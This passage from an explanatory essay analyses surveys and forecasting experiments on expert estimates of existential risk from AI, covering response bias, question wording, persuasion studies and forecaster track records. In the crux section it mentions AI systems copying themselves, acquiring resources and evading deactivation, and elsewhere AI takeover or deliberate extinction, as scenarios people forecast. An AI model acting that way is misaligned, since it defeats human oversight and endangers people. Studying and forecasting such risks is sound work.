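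The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the middle half of answers to the general wording of the question spans 19 percentage points. The median is 5%, so that range must start between 0% and 5% and end between 19% and 24%. The mean is 16.2%, which implies that the most worried quarter of respondents gave an average answer somewhere between about 30% and 60%. Estimates of 1% and 20% are therefore both well within the range of opinion in the field.

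The median describes a typical researcher's answer, but a government that considered every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the median stays the same however high the answers above it are. In the earlier worked example, using the mean instead of the median would change the best policy from a pause to a shutdown.

Careless answers affect the mean more, however. Some people write 50% when they have no idea, and a few dozen such answers would noticeably raise the mean. Neither average is exactly the right number for the decision rule, since respondents presumably allowed for the precautions they expect people to take.

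Language models give much more uniform answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 models from 33 developers answered the general wording of the question. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models learned from much the same text, including a great deal of commentary on these surveys. Averaging five runs for each model also evened out some of the variation.

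### How much the wording matters

Respondents were randomly assigned one of the three direct questions, so differences between the results are unlikely to reflect different kinds of people. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. Yet the mean estimate was 19.4% for the narrower outcome and 16.2% for the broader one, and the medians were 10% and 5%. The gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The narrower question probably drew higher estimates because naming a mechanism made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

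Answers to the long-run question were inconsistent in the other direction. An "extremely bad" effect includes extinction and perhaps other disasters, and respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists. The mean should therefore have been at least about as high as for the general wording, but it was only 9%. The most likely reason is that dividing 100 points among five outcomes made respondents consider the good ones as well.

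Answers about timing depended even more on how the question was asked. Some participants named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability, and their answers implied an even chance within 17 years. Others estimated the probability by fixed years, and their answers implied an even chance within 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events sound nearly identical.

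Grace and colleagues accept that effects this large cast doubt on the accuracy of the forecasts, but the inconsistencies in the risk estimates are smaller. The median stayed between 5% and 10% under every wording. This adequately supports the statement that researchers typically see a risk of several per cent, but only weakly supports claims that depend on whether the figure is 5% or 10%.

The definition of a catastrophe matters more than sentence structure. In autumn 2025, 272 international experts assessed 24 risks from AI in a three-round Delphi study. The resulting paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. With practical countermeasures in place, five risks still exceeded 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment.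 These numbers look far more alarming than those of the Expert Survey, but the study's examples of a catastrophe included a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause.

The Expert Survey's own definition also causes misunderstanding, because the direct questions all included disempowerment as well as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a wave of headlines in January 2024 reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Nobody knows how respondents would have divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment, and Grace lists this among the survey's real weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics. Some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace thinks literal extinction may account for only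 a small part of the total.

### Do the questions presuppose doom?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made a broader criticism, telling Scientific American that the questions presuppose doom. He is partly right, because the long-run question assumes that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Researchers who think this will never happen had to set that opinion aside to answer, and quoting the result as a plain forecast leaves out the condition. The three direct questions contain no such assumption, and a respondent who found the idea absurd could enter zero. Still, a question that names only one terrible outcome draws attention to it, and the difference between 9% and 16.2% suggests that this raises the estimates.

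Respondents with little practice in thinking about rare events may also write a small round number such as "5%" when their real belief is closer to one in a million. Some evidence for this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting experiment whose organisers also surveyed college graduates. Graduates who first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower than those who answered in the ordinary way.

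Grace replies that someone who thinks the risk is tiny and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. If 5% means less than 1%, it is also unclear what the many people who wrote 10%, 20% or 50% meant, and it would be odd if many people actually believed the risk was above 10% but hardly any believed it was around 5%. Grace adds that only one team has observed the lightning effect, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are better.

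These replies are convincing evidence that the typical researcher does not consider the risk negligible, but weaker evidence that the numbers are precise. Someone torn between 3% and 8% will probably write 5%, and a shift in belief from 6% to 9% may appear as a jump from 5% to 10%, or not at all.

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London object to asking researchers for such probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), they argue that doing so treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves them no way to describe the risks in other terms. They also point out that the organisation that ran the survey has a particular interest in existential risk.

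Grace agrees that the estimates are rough and that nobody should act on the exact figures. The AI Impacts FAQ defends surveys by noting that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which a survey can refute even if every individual forecast is poor. It adds that governments have to bet on the future when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology, and that the guesses of many informed people may be better than those of whoever is in charge. The first argument seems stronger, since it requires only that the answers be sincere.

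### Who answered and who did not

In 2023, 85% of the researchers invited to the survey did not take part. If researchers who fear AI were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is.

Grace and colleagues checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents by looking up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Industry and academia had the same median estimate, 5%, and well-cited researchers answered much like everyone else. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers with a first degree from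 Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, so including a proportionate share of them would have made the results slightly more pessimistic.

This test can detect bias only if the bias is related to traits such as sex, region or employer. Two men of the same age at the same university may differ in how much they fear AI, and therefore in how willing they are to answer a survey about it, but public information would not show that difference.

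Other evidence bears on whether fear of AI led people to take part. The vague invitation gave them little reason to expect questions about extinction, and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so hardly anyone quit when those questions came up. Grace also sent the 2022 invitations under various logos, including that of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the logo made no systematic difference to the response rate. Only 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median answer to the direct questions was still 5%. This is probably the best reply to the charge of self-selection, because people with no particular interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken part out of fear.

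It also means that the typical 5% comes partly from people who have barely considered the matter. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. One could conclude that reflection makes people more worried, or that worried people reflect more, and the survey cannot tell these apart. (An appendix to the journal version reports a much larger difference on the long-run question, with 71% of the more thoughtful group giving an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%. This must be a mistake, because another table there gives the same group a median of 5%.)

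Even if the 85% of invited researchers who did not respond would all have answered zero, the mean for everyone invited would be 15% of 16.2%, or about 2.4%. That is far lower than the risk reported in headlines, but still well above the 0.5% at which safety tests became worthwhile in the earlier example. The true mean for the field is almost certainly higher than 2.4%, because some of the researchers who did not respond were surely worried too.

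Some critics suspect that the survey's funding influences its results. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the 2023 round. Grace answers that much of the funding went to the participants, and that spending about $100,000 on reducing bias would be a strange way to please a donor who wanted bias. The full questionnaire and the anonymised data are public, which is perhaps more reassuring, since sceptics can analyse the answers themselves.

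Surveys by other teams give mixed support. In 2019, researchers put the long-run question to authors at the same two conferences that Grace's team used in 2016 and 2022, and 524 responded, about 20% of those invited. The median chance they gave an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in any of Grace's rounds. In 2022, 36% of the 327 computational linguists who answered another group's survey agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic. Optimists may still consider disaster a serious risk. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

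### The 2024 round

Grace's team carried out the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people invited by mistake.

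The median for the general wording was now 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. SMARTmania's Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives similar results for the 1,489 people who answered one of the direct questions. Portfolio reports that across the three wordings, 51% put the risk at 10% or higher and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

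The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half of the respondents have reached 10%, and then it jumps. If the two people at 5% in the invented group of ten had said 10%, the median would have doubled and the mean would have risen by one point. Something similar seems to have happened in the survey. When the three direct questions for 2023 are combined, about 47% of respondents answered 10% or higher, so the increase to 51% is roughly four people in every hundred. The response rate was also lower than the year before, so a difference of that size could come from a change in who replied.

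Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because Grace's team surveys people who have published at certain conferences, and those companies publish less and less there. The answers were also 21 months old when published. In late 2026 they were still the most recent risk estimates from a large sample of AI researchers.

The 2024 round also shows that researchers can agree on the risk and still disagree about policy. Asked which worldwide pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% of participants chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one, according to Portfolio. If the two groups of respondents are comparable, at least a sixth of researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or higher but did not want AI to slow down. If the survey kept its 2023 instruction that any change in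 speed would affect all projects equally, worry about rivals getting ahead cannot explain their choice. They may expect large benefits from AI, or doubt that extra time would make it safer. Support was much broader for giving safety research a higher priority, which 72% favoured.

In 2023, 55% of the 671 participants who received the question said that concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, either almost entirely or to a large extent. Yet researchers in the field typically put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or 10%.

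### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan's team in London surveyed AI researchers without asking them for probabilities. The team listed people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were unpaid. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. It analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited. More than three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and 71% had doctorates.

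Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories, with up to three categories per reply. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%, while existential risk was at 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to a public debate that they say pays too much attention to extreme risks. They conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers come mainly from how people use it. Someone who had read only the Expert Survey might suspect that one of the two teams is wrong.

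However, the Expert Survey asked how likely a catastrophe is, while the London team asked which single danger worries people most. A researcher may give human extinction a 5% chance at some point in the future but still name fake news as the top worry because a flood of it seems practically certain.

Portfolio reports that 83% of participants in the 2024 round of the Expert Survey thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. 46% and 43% thought the same of the two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals. These participants came from the same sample whose median risk estimate was 10%.

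The figure for existential risk also depends on how the replies were coded. The London team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though some of these replies express much the same fear in different words. Together the four categories come to 10.4%, about as much as the most common worry. That is an upper limit, because one reply could count in several categories and not everyone who mentioned alignment was thinking of a catastrophe. It was hard for any one danger to score high when each person gave one worry and the replies were divided into 51 categories.

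The result is still informative. If people worried about dangers in proportion to the expected loss, a 5% chance of losing everything would worry them more than almost any other harm on the list, but for most researchers it evidently does not. They may care mainly about what happens in their own lifetimes, prefer to worry about problems they can do something about, or not take their own 5% estimate very seriously. The last possibility would support the critics of the Expert Survey, but neither survey can show how common it is. The further conclusion that researchers consider AI a normal technology is harder to defend, since 51% of the London respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, although they were not given a definition of the term. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%).

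Grace considers the London survey the weaker of the two, citing its lower response rate, its exclusion of about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, and the absence of any reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. Grace is not a neutral judge, but the figures are right. O'Donovan and colleagues also assume some self-selection in their sample. The survey's advantage is that it reached beyond authors at a few elite conferences to people who apply AI in other sciences or study its effects on society.

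### Samples of people who are already concerned

Estimates are much higher among people who work on the danger full-time. In February 2026, the organisers of an event for leaders in existential-risk work asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The median respondent in this group gave an even chance that AI would be able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2033.

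One explanation is that these people know the arguments best. Another is that people who consider the risk high are more likely to make a career of reducing it, just as people who believe in God are more likely to become priests. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A survey at Harvard University shows how strongly selection can affect results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event on the subject answered a question adapted from the general wording of 2023. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers and well above that of the leaders in the field. They had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, which probably explains much of the difference. Knowledge of the arguments is unlikely to explain why a public audience was more worried than the specialists.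 The question also mentioned AI development being "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine a world without precautions, and they chose from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number. The survey took place more than two years after the 2023 one, and AI had become far more capable in that time.

Small polls by news outlets need similar caution. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports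 that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

Even if Cybernews had picked these 103 researchers at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. "Plausible" does not correspond to a specific probability, and a "major risk to humanity" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. The share who favoured slowing down or stopping is higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in the 2024 Expert Survey, but the samples and questions differ too much for this to be good evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

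The table lists the surveys most directly relevant to the risk. "General wording" means the Expert Survey's question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no cause or deadline specified.

| Survey and date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey, June–August 2022 | 738 authors from two conferences (17% of those invited) | General wording, 149 answers | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
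| Expert Survey, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals (15%) | General wording, 1,321 answers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert Survey, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six sources (10% replied) | General wording | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints (4%) | Greatest worry about AI, in their own words | 3.4% named existential risk |
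| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 international experts | Catastrophe by 2030, for example over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Existential-risk leaders, February 2026 | 59 attendees of one event | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Harvard audience, published March 2026 | People attending an event on AI risk | Adapted from the general wording, with development "unimpeded" | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |
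| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI research | Whether self-improving AI could plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% "very", 33% "somewhat" |

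## What happened when forecasters and specialists tried to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, has twice tested whether people disagree about the risk because they have not heard each other's arguments. If so, their estimates should move closer after enough discussion. Both times, the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they had started.

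### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions that both groups could accept.

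Participants deliberated in four stages, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). They worked in teams, wrote out the reasons for their forecasts and commented on each other's. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers instead paid bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

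The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, a broader category, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups were further apart on AI than on any other danger, and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is.

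Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but makes sense if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where they could not be proved wrong any time soon. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The extreme forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems should be alarmed about later decades and fairly relaxed about the next two years. That expectation does not as easily explain why they overestimated other participants' worry.

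Several participants blamed the format. In comments under the institute's announcement, one recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such a complicated subject. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a few months of discussing them alongside dozens of other questions was too little time to absorb them.

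### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The institute designed its second experiment to address these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023 and dealt only with AI.

The organisers chose 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The organisers selected the two groups because they disagreed, so the groups' medians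 don't measure how common either view is.

All participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrow, covering extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A comfortable future under the permanent control of AI would not count.

The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators occasionally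 stepped in when a discussion turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
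| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' median estimates moved slightly closer together. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, excluding one who corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose, but their mean fell.

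Little of this small convergence came from persuasion. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to discuss the dangers of AI. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because of this attention or the regulation they now expected. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. Only one cited a better understanding of the evidence, specifically on how often other species died out after humans arrived.

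Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's list of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own list, and vice versa. For example, both groups listed as sceptical arguments that killing every human would be very hard and that the case for danger rests mostly on theory. The match suggests that each group had at least heard the other's case, although the researchers judged the match themselves and some participants still felt that the other side had missed their point.

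### How to measure a crux

A question is a good crux for someone if they are unsure of the answer and learning it would change their estimate of the risk a lot. An event that would greatly raise their estimate is still a poor crux if they are sure it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two requirements in a measure called the value of information.

Their example is an imaginary participant, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI systems will copy themselves and avoid being shut down. If they do, her estimate will rise to 28%. Her present estimate has to be the weighted average of her two possible future ones, which fixes what she must think if the event does not happen:

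20% = 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × x, so x ≈ 15.7%

By 2030, then, she will have moved either up by 8 points or down by about 4. The measure uses logarithms to score each move, because going from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than going from 15% to 18%. If p is the old estimate and q the new one, the score is

q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

With logarithms to base 10, the rise to 28% scores about 0.0080 and the fall to 15.7% about 0.0027. Their average, weighted by 0.35 and 0.65, is 0.0045. If an oracle told Alice whether AI would cause a catastrophe, the same calculation would give 0.217. The crux is therefore worth about 2% of what the oracle could tell her, which is similar to the best cruxes the concerned group found.

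A related measure compares two people and estimates how much closer they will be, on average, once they know the answer.

### Which cruxes mattered

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took each person about ten minutes apiece and four that took about an hour apiece. All but one had a deadline around 2030.

The question that would bring the most pairs of opponents closer was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant put the probability of such a finding at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%. It would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%.

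Rosenberg and colleagues work through one typical pair, a sceptic and a concerned participant given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely changes, so the gap widens to about 30 points. If METR does not find them, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap narrows to about 19 points. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combine into roughly 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point smaller than the original. On the study's logarithmic scale, that reduction is about 5% of the disagreement.

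The average future gap is 22.7 points if we calculate it with Yael's own 31.5%, the same as today, because nobody can expect to change their mind in a particular direction, or they would already have done so. The gap narrows by one point only because Blake is more confident than Yael that METR will find nothing, so the METR question will narrow the gap mainly if Blake is right.

The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect a more than 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because that alone would raise their present estimate above 0.1%.

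Some popular topics of argument turned out not to be cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate at all on learning whether US growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, whether the government made developers test AI systems before release, or whether AI systems wrote several leading apps and academic review articles on their own.

Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from one about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates, in which case the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would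 make no difference to them, so resolving the question would probably push the two groups further apart. Participants seem to have assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only for good reasons, so they probably did not mean that they would just follow the crowd. They did not make the same assumption about the other side.

These figures are not very reliable. One question concerned two AI disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17%, lower than their starting estimate, when they spent an hour. They also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet the prospect of such policies was the main reason they gave for lowering their estimates that spring. Several cruxes together might explain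 more of the gap than any one of them, but the study did not measure how people would react if several came true.

Most of the cruxes are still open, and some cannot resolve before 2030 because they depend on polls or panels in that year. At least one, that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, has in substance come true. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Another crux, about AI's skill at forecasting, looks close to settled. The concerned group gave it 33% and the sceptics 19%, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. By the participants' own reckoning, neither result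 should change the argument much, since both questions scored close to zero as cruxes.

### The next thousand years

The disagreement looks different over a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe drop in human well-being.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes (medians) | Concerned | Sceptics |
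|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

The groups also agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with sceptics putting the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics expected the later date because a long tail of tasks would still need people, robotics would progress slowly, and society might decide against using powerful AI widely or find it too expensive.

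The disagreement is therefore only partly about timing. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in how they reason about the future in general. The sceptics distrust long theoretical arguments and expect the world to change slowly, while the concerned group considers past rates of change a poor guide to something as new as superhuman AI. This conclusion is plausible, but they based it on reading what participants wrote and did not test whether the same people divide in the same way on other subjects.

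Many sceptics did not think their low estimates justified doing nothing. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with 32% for the concerned group. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such a disaster should get the same policy response, because both are far too high. That person thinks the important precautions are already worthwhile at 1%.

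### An evening at Harvard

People can change their minds much faster when the arguments are new to them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human survival. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

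About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. The median answer for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand raised their estimates more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. People also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers.

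Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and Soares is a leading advocate of the view that the event presented. They acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk may feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison group and did not poll the audience again weeks later. The audience was self-selected and already worried, so the result is little evidence of how a sceptical audience would react. A lecture with a sceptic as the main speaker might have moved newcomers just as far the other way.

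The pattern fits the institute's experiments. Hearing the arguments for the first time can change a person's estimate considerably, but further exposure changes it less and less. Two people who have each spent years on the subject learn little from hearing the case again.

### Can track records settle whom to trust?

When argument fails, the two groups can still be compared by how accurate their forecasts have been so far. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Several were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned in 2022 to what happened.

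| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, but the groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, the specialists more so. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Someone who habitually expects technology to advance quickly would have made the same pattern of errors as the specialists, so their better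 results on AI may partly reflect optimism about technology in general.

Newer forecasts have also lagged behind AI progress. The institute now runs a panel called LEAP, which collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined it in August 2025 and reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 94% in September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.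 In the December 2024 round of the Expert Survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on overall employment and growth by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a different survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median forecasts were also fairly close on tests of computer use and software engineering, and were far off only on cybersecurity, where the median was 20 points too low. Forecasts seem to have been much more accurate for the months ahead than for the years ahead.

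The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The data therefore do not support the conclusion that the people who were right about AI's abilities are also right about extinction. Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts did give lower estimates of every danger, but that skill is different from understanding AI. A commenter on the institute's announcement named a few forecasters and forecasting groups with outstanding records who put the risk from AI above the typical superforecaster's figure, but admitted that the sample was small and open to cherry-picking.

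There are good reasons to doubt that forecasting skill carries over to extinction risk. Most evidence of that skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, whereas the risk estimates look ahead more than seventy. Skill on one kind of question can also fail to transfer to another. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year before AI systems matched the best human forecasters, the institute found that the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Estimates of extinction risk depend on many such conditions. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still not know whether a superintelligence would try to harm anyone, or whether governments would stop it in time.

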